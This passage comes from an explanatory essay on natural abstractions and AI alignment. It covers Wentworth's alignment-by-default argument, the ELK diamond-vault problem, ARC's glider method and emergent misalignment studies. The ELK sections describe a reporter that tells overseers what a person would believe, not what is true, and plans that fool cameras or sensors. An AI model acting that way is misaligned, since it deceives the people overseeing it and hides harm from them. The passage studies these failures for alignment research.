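Much of the positive evidence comes from networks that are already similar. Wentworth and Lorell cite Huh and colleagues' results and the success of merging separate networks as evidence that modern networks largely converge on common internal representations. This is a reasonable reading for modern networks, but DragonGod's claim covers far more than those.

Many of these networks use transformers, and nearly all are trained with some form of gradient descent. Most learned from photographs people chose to take and sentences people chose to write. A photograph usually has a recognisable object near the middle, and a caption names it. Two networks may both develop a simple embedding of "tree" because people photograph trees and write about them.

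Common ancestry can strongly affect how well embeddings match. Among the text models that Jha and colleagues used, GTE's vectors matched Stella's perfectly without translation but did not match GTR's at all. Similarly, Huh and colleagues found that CLIP agreed with language models more than other vision models did, presumably because its training included captions. The agreement fell after further training to classify images.

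Shared history also reduces the number of independent tests. Suppose all 20 networks in a study have a simple embedding of "tree". If they were independent random draws from the efficient representations, we could conclude with 95% confidence that at least 86% of efficient representations have one. If their common data and methods made them equivalent to three independent draws, we could conclude only that at least 37% do, and for a single draw, only 5%. Five independent draws would be enough to conclude that most do, so the evidence is limited mainly by a shortage of networks with independent origins.

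Huh and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They note that researchers often try to make AI systems reason like people, and that some designs run better than others on available hardware, so systems may converge on human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. They also limit their argument to systems that perform many tasks. A system that only predicts protein structures might have little in common with one that keeps a car in its lane.

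Comparisons with brains help, since brains don't share the networks' architecture or training method. But the monkeys and people in the experiments on learning from a few examples were also looking at photographs. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) examines networks that predict how a visual scene will change, and tests the hypothesis that all sufficiently capable models of the same environment should converge. The experiments partly supported this, but also found limits that depended on the architecture, even though the environment was kept fixed.

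Researchers could better separate the possible causes by training the same architecture on photographs, radar and touch, and then training different architectures on each. A concept that remained easy to read across all these changes would be much better evidence for DragonGod's claim than one that appeared in twenty networks trained on captioned photographs.

### A direct test of the proposal

Researchers could test the proposal by measuring the length of one concept's rule in the same way in many models and ordering the models by efficiency.

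"Tree" would be a suitable concept if people had marked the trees in a large set of pictures. Every model would receive the same pictures and labels in the same order. Researchers would then use the online code and the same families of probes to estimate the length of the reading rule in each model.

They would need a separate measure of efficiency that didn't involve trees. One option is the total description length used to define epiplexity, with the same time limit for every model. They would also have to fix the amount of training data in advance or report it separately. Ordering models by size or test scores wouldn't be enough, because a larger model can predict slightly better while being much less efficient. Huh and colleagues say that scaling may be enough to produce convergence even if it isn't efficient.

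The test would also need control concepts, such as an arbitrary group of objects ("tree, spoon or left-facing horse") that appears as often as trees. If the rules for "tree" and for the arbitrary group became shorter at the same rate, the better models might just make everything easier to read. Wide layers alone can do this. With 4,096 neurons, a linear probe can usually fit any set of yes-or-no labels for 4,097 pictures, so researchers would have to compare layers of similar width or reduce them to the same number of dimensions.

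The proposal would gain support for this class of models if the rule for "tree" were short in most models above a chosen level of efficiency and the rule for the control were long. If equally efficient models had rules of very different lengths, that would count against the claim that most efficient models have a short rule. The relation between efficiency and rule length might also reverse at some point. In the experiments with cellular automata, enough computing power seemed to make high-level patterns unnecessary, so the models with the shortest rules for "tree" might lie in the middle of the range.

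No published study seems to have made this whole comparison. Voita and Titov measured description lengths for single concepts, but only in the layers of one language model and a partly random version of it. Sutter et al. followed one variable through models of several sizes and stages of training, but measured swap accuracy with different maps instead of description length. Gröger et al. and You et al. compared hundreds of pairs of models, but they ordered the models by capability or size and measured the similarity of whole representations.

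## Human values, and embeddings that are easy to reach but not intended

DragonGod and Wentworth were interested in natural concepts mainly because of human values. If a system learns a simple embedding of human values while learning to predict the world, people might be able to make that embedding the system's goal without first writing down everything they care about.

### Alignment by default

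In 2020, Wentworth estimated a roughly 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict, including neural networks, would end up with a simple embedding of human values. If they did, he saw a 10–20% chance that AI would turn out aligned by a route he called "alignment by default", which makes the overall chance of success 7–14%. He was therefore more doubtful about pointing to the embedding than about whether it would exist.

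First, one learner studies unlabelled data and builds a predictive model that happens to include human values. A second learner then gets access to this model, along with examples that people have labelled good or bad. Some labels are wrong, because people overlook or misjudge things. The second learner can predict most labels by reusing the existing embedding of human values, which takes far fewer examples than learning the concept from scratch. But it could predict the labels even better by modelling the labellers, including their mistakes. Wentworth suggested that moderately noisy labels might prevent this. The labels have to be accurate enough for human values to explain them well, but too noisy for a model of the labelling process to be worth its extra complexity.

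An invented example shows how wide this window might be. Suppose half the labels are "good", so each takes one bit to record without any rule. Specifying the embedding of human values takes 100 bits, and specifying a model of the labellers takes 10,000. The labellers make predictable mistakes in 5% of cases, and in a noisy version of the example, 20% of the labels also flip at random. A learner that prefers the shortest total description will start using the embedding of human values once it saves 100 bits on the labels, and will switch to the model of the labellers once its better predictions save enough bits to offset its greater length.

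| Random flips | Length of the labeller model | Labels before human values pay off | Labels before the labeller model overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 bits | 140 | 35,000 |
| 20% | 10,000 bits | 450 | 177,000 |
| 20% | 120 bits | 450 | 357 |

Random noise makes the window much wider, as Wentworth hoped. But the last row is probably more realistic for a system that has learned from human writing. Such a system has to predict what people say about all kinds of outcomes, so its model may already contain a simple embedding of "what a labeller would say". If that embedding takes only 120 bits to specify, human values don't give the shortest description at any number of labels.

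### The things people care about

Wentworth later explained that he had given 70% to a different claim, namely that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and the *inputs* to human values, meaning the things people care about, are natural abstractions. By then he had raised it to at least 85%. He was less certain that "human values" is itself a natural abstraction, mainly because values can differ so much between distant cultures.

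For example, people in many cultures might recognise liberty, health and friendship but disagree about how much of one to give up for another. Suppose that a model has simple embeddings of ten such things, and that a person's values are a weighted sum of them with 32 possible weights for each. Specifying the weights takes 50 bits, so the sum has a simple embedding, but so do about 10^15 other sums with different weights. These sums resemble the mixtures of a gear's velocity and temperature, which are easy to compute but no learner has a reason to prefer. Actual values are surely more complicated than a weighted sum, but the example shows how a combination could fail to be natural even if every input is.

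### Too many natural concepts

On 5 December 2022, Steiner objected that there are too many natural abstractions. He traced the many concepts called "human values" to the several vocabularies people use to describe each other. If none of these concepts is natural, the plan to point a system at human values fails. If one is natural, it seems just as plausible that nearly all of them are, and there may even be a continuum of them.

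Steiner concluded that when there are many similar candidates, the structure of the world provides most of the information needed to pick out a target, rather than almost all of it, and people must be more careful about the examples they provide and how they tell good results from bad ones. They may still need many more examples. Choosing among 1,000 known candidates takes only ten bits of information, but if a rival concept agrees with the intended one in 999 of 1,000 ordinary cases, people need about 3,000 random examples for a 95% chance of including even one case where the two differ.

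A day later, Steiner added that neural networks may be too "lazy" to find every useful concept. Once a network has one way of solving a problem, it gains little from finding another, so which candidates it learns could depend on its random starting point.

DragonGod's reply, that AI systems will tend to use the most natural candidate, helps only if that candidate is a good target. In *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions*, DragonGod defines "ideal values" as the part of human values that fully informed people would be happy for powerful systems to optimise. A weaker version includes whatever systems could optimise without causing an existential catastrophe. But DragonGod guesses that the most natural concept is the "minimal latents" of ideal values, the minimal model of what different versions of them have in common.

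The commenter who saw this as a concession argued that a system would then learn something other than the values people want it to optimise. DragonGod answered that most other models of human values imply the minimal one. The commenter objected that this explained how a system would get the minimal model but not what anyone could use it for. DragonGod replied that optimising the minimal model would be existentially safe, but gave no argument for this.

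I think the commenter was right about the argument as it stands. If AI systems use the most natural concept, and that concept isn't ideal values, then DragonGod's ranking predicts that they will use it instead of ideal values. The reply succeeds only if that concept is also safe. DragonGod's companion post includes the hypothesis that ideal values have a broad neighbourhood in which every point is a suitable target. If so, the minimal latents would only have to lie somewhere in that neighbourhood, but neither post gives a reason to believe that they do.

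The part that different versions of human values share is a poor thing to maximise, because it gives no weight to anything they disagree about. Suppose one version includes survival and freedom, a second survival and friendship, and a third survival and knowledge. They share only survival. A system that maximised survival alone might lock everybody in a well-guarded bunker, which is bad by the standards of all three. The shared part could still be useful as a minimum standard that any plan has to meet.

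### Reporting the truth or predicting what people believe

Researchers have most carefully studied the case in which a learner models its labellers. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor takes the start of a video from the vault's camera and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the rest of the video. The system then searches for actions whose predicted videos look good to people. Some of those actions might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake or put a picture in front of the camera.

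The predictor has to work out what happens in the vault to know what the camera will show, so it should contain information about the theft. Christiano and colleagues want to train a *reporter*, an additional part of the network that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They consider two rules that a reporter might learn:

- The *direct translator* finds the predictor's own variables for the location of the diamond and converts them into an answer.
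- The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the video, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as the answer.

People can only reliably label situations they understand. In those situations the two rules give the same answers, so both fit the training data perfectly. They differ when a theft leaves no visible trace, which is when an honest answer matters most. If the labelers make any mistakes, the human simulator fits better because it reproduces them.

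Both rules are embeddings in DragonGod's sense. The translator embeds "the diamond is in the room", and the simulator embeds "a person would think that the diamond is in the room". A preference for simple rules would solve the problem if the translator were always simpler. Christiano and colleagues expect it to be simpler when the predictor and people divide the world in similar ways, because the translator then needs only a definition for each human concept, while the simulator needs a model of how people reason.

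But the simulator's length depends only on the human model, while the translator's length depends on how far the predictor's variables are from human concepts. Finding the diamond may be easy if the predictor represents rigid bodies, but the translator gets longer if it has to work from molecules, atoms or quantum fields. Eventually the human simulator becomes simpler than the translator, and a penalty on complexity favours the simulator even though it is the wrong rule.

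DragonGod's criterion also fails in this counterexample, since a representation that needs such a long rule has no simple embedding of "diamond". If "diamond" is natural, the translator should stay short, but the proposal doesn't imply that an intended concept will be simpler than its rivals, so the simulator could still be shorter. Christiano and colleagues assume that the simulator must contain its own model of human reasoning, but a predictor that has learned from human writing might already have one that the simulator could reuse.

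### Penalties on time and other resources

A penalty on computing time is more promising, because the direct translator can look up results that the predictor has already computed, while the human simulator has to infer a set of beliefs from the video. The larger the predictor, the more computation the translator can reuse.

This advantage disappears if the training questions require only fairly easy human reasoning. The simulator's running time is then roughly constant, but a translator for a predictor with 10^13 variables may have to look at very many of them. Harder questions might help, but only if the translator can answer them with less computation than the simulator. Questions about an encrypted message, for example, could be too hard for both. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a set of questions that would give the translator a lasting advantage, and they considered this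 counterexample much weaker than the earlier ones.

They also considered penalizing the reporter for how much of the predictor's computation it needs before it can answer. Suppose that a thief covers the camera with a picture, and the picture rips long after the theft. The translator can answer once the predictor has computed that the diamond is gone, but the simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether a person will notice the rip. The order is reversed if a thief first makes the camera permanently unreliable and then decides whether to steal the diamond, because the predictor can compute what people will believe before it computes what will happen. A reporter that gives whichever answer is available first would dishonestly report the belief in such cases.

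Another possible penalty applies to reporters that would work with many predictors. A human simulator would, because it needs only the video, whereas a translator depends on the details of one predictor. The counterexample is a simulator that first checks whether it is attached to the expected predictor and gives nonsense answers if it isn't. If the predictor has a short description, as a simulation of simple physical laws might, this check adds very little to the simulator's length.

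Comparing answers across many situations might reveal a human simulator, since it might report tampering in one case but not in a nearly identical one where the tampering is slightly harder to see. But a reporter could instead learn to give whatever answers look consistent to people. Christiano and colleagues suspected that this would always be possible, but they did not suspect that it would always take less computation than honest translation.

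Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a public competition that attracted 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. One proposal was to require the reporter's answers to change continuously with the predictor's state. For example, in a series of thefts, a thief might put up a screen in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until it goes up entirely between two camera frames. The true answer barely changes from one theft to the next, but the human simulator's answer flips as soon as the screen goes up too fast for the camera to capture. The counterexample is a predictor that describes the world in sentences. Inserting "not" into a sentence changes the predictor's state only slightly but greatly changes what it represents, so the honest reporter could be less continuous than the human simulator.

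These counterexamples are worst cases. Each shows that some conceivable predictor would defeat a method, but the predictors people build may not. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a solution for the worst case exists. The counterexamples do establish that a low description length, a short running time and agreement with every label do not prove that a rule reads the intended concept.

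### Gliders and strawberries

The Alignment Research Center then tried to point to a concept through the reason for a correlation. Its *Finding gliders in the game of life* explains the idea with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. A *glider* is a pattern of five live cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps if nothing is in its way.

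Some imaginary scientists know none of this. They have two sensors, A and B, on cells 25 squares apart along a diagonal. Each sensor fires when its cell is on, which happens on 0.1% of steps. If the sensors were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of steps, but they see this on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often. They suspect that an object travels from A to B, and they train a model that predicts the sensor readings accurately. The model works by filling a grid at random and running the rules of the game.

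The scientists next look for an explanation, within the model, of why the pattern is so common. Sometimes the five cells of a glider appear by chance on the diagonal, nothing gets in the way, and the glider reaches A and then, 100 steps later, B. To judge a new instance of the pattern, the scientists check whether those events happened in the model. If they did, a glider caused the pattern. If two separate gliders happened to hit the sensors, the readings would be the same but the explanation would not apply.

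In the vault, the method would look for the normal reason the camera shows a diamond, which is that light from a diamond reaches a working camera. If a predicted video showed a diamond for some other reason, such as a picture in front of the lens, the method would flag it. It wouldn't need labelled examples of undetectable thefts, which nobody can provide. Pointing would depend on why the observations usually go together rather than on which rule best fits the labels.

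One difficulty with the method is that an explanation may include rare alternative causes, such as other patterns that happen to trigger both sensors. To exclude these, the Center suggests looking for any explanation that covers, say, 99.9% of the correlation in the training data but not the new case. If there is one, the new case is suspicious. But this test is too strict without some restriction on the explanations. Every new case has some unusual feature, and an explanation that only covers cases without that feature would still account for nearly all the training data, so every new case would look suspicious.

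A machine that produces gliders is another problem. Its gliders are real, but the method might reject them because gliders form by chance in the original explanation. The Center hoped to separate the glider from its origin by looking for the *latest* common cause of the two readings, but wasn't sure this would work.

For strawberries, the same approach would point to whatever normally makes redness, seeds, shape and flavour occur together, including how strawberries grow. This implies, surprisingly, that an exact atomic copy of a strawberry isn't a strawberry, because its properties come from a copying machine rather than the usual process. The Center came to regard this as the right result, partly because a person who asked an AI system to move them across a room would not want it to kill them and create a perfect copy on the other side.

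The strawberry and its copy are in the same physical state, so a reading rule can distinguish them only if it uses information about their history. A world model that keeps only what helps to predict the future might discard that history, just as the causal state of the endless small world doesn't record its first word. A concept defined by how an object came about may therefore have no embedding in some efficient representations, even if it is the concept people want.

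### Narrow training and general misbehaviour

Experiments on language models give some evidence about which rules models learn when several fit the training data. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that language models trained to write code with hidden security flaws also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families, model sizes and training methods, including training only a single rank-1 adapter. Such an adapter responds to one direction in a layer's input and adds a multiple of one direction to its output. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, training adjusts 8,192 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. If such a small change can make a model misbehave in general, the model probably already contained most of what it needed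 to do so.

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues compared the general change with a narrow one in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026). They could train a model to misbehave only in the domain of the training examples, but they had to penalise changes to its behaviour elsewhere. The general change was more efficient, meaning that it fitted the training data better than a narrow change of the same size. It was also more stable, because small disturbances harmed its performance less.

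A model trained to give bad answers about medicine may learn to give bad answers in general because "give bad answers" has a shorter description than "give bad answers about medicine, and good answers otherwise". If every training example is about medicine, the added condition never improves a prediction, so a learner that prefers short rules will leave it out. More examples of the same kind don't help, just as a child can't tell "apple" from "fruit" by seeing more apples. This explanation assumes that the model already has a simple embedding of "bad answer" that covers many subjects.

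Two findings by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, are consistent with this view. They varied the learning schedule to look for other solutions to one narrow training task, but found no strong runs that fit the training data as well while keeping the model better aligned in general. They could also use a model's activations on particular questions before narrow training to predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. Where the misbehaviour spreads therefore seems to depend partly on how the model already represents the questions.

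Other researchers doubt that the effect is so orderly. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Once the researchers made the lengths similar, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. The paper finds only limited evidence for stable internal signs of misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that scores for the same answers can change substantially with the judge or the threshold, and that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. It calls the reason for the broad generalisation an open question.

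The experiments make it plausible that language models have value-laden directions that are easy to reach, but they don't show that any of these directions represents human values. The judges in such tests read the model's answers, so a direction for "sounds like a villain" would produce much the same scores as one for "harms people". *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites one paper that treats a model's character as the latent variable behind emergent misalignment and another that reports the same effect from training on aesthetic preferences. Both papers would fit better with a direction for a kind of character than with one for harm itself.

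The results are also mixed evidence for alignment by default. A few examples can move a model along a broad direction, which is encouraging if that direction is the intended one. But Betley and colleagues' examples covered only code, and the models changed their answers on other subjects too. Good examples could likewise lead a model to a concept much broader than the intended one, or to one that differs from it in situations the examples don't cover.

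### Optimising a concept

An embedding that agrees with people in almost every case can still be dangerous as a goal. Tests usually measure its accuracy on typical cases, but a system that optimises for it looks for the cases with the highest scores, and these may be the ones where the embedding is wrong.

Suppose the true value of an action follows the standard normal distribution, and a reading rule gives that value exactly for all but one in a million actions. For the exceptions, perhaps because the action tampers with a sensor, the rule gives 10 whatever the true value is. If researchers test the rule on 10,000 random actions, there is a 99% chance that they will find no errors.

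A system that picks the highest-scoring of 100 random actions will almost always choose a good one, with an average true value of about 2.5. The same rule gives a worse outcome when the system chooses among 10 million actions. About ten of them will have a false score of 10, and no accurate score is likely to be much above 5, so the system will almost certainly choose one of the ten. Their average true value is zero, no better than an action picked at random.

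The example treats the errors as unrelated to the true value. In the vault, they could be much worse than average, because an action that fools the camera may also let a thief take the diamond. Errors could also come from the concept itself, not only from the rule. People form their values in ordinary situations, and a strong optimiser might create situations no one has considered, where versions of "human values" that used to agree give opposite answers.

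A milder use of the same rule avoids much of the problem. Suppose the system picks at random from all the actions that score at least 2.5, instead of taking the one with the highest score. About one action in 160 scores that high, so only about one in 6,200 of those actions has a false score. The average true value is 2.8, and the chance of picking an action with a false score stays the same however many actions the system considers.

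Christiano and colleagues also suggest a less ambitious use of human concepts, which is to ask an AI system only about plain facts, such as whether people are alive and well and whether the sensors still work normally. People's future selves would answer the harder question of what they want. The concepts in these factual questions are more likely than "human values" to have simple embeddings in many models, and a good plan should rarely produce cases where the answer is ambiguous.

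This still requires a reporter that tells the truth about those facts. The calculation for the milder use also assumes that the actions are a random sample. If the system designs its plans to pass the check, plans that fool the reporter could be far more common than one in a million.
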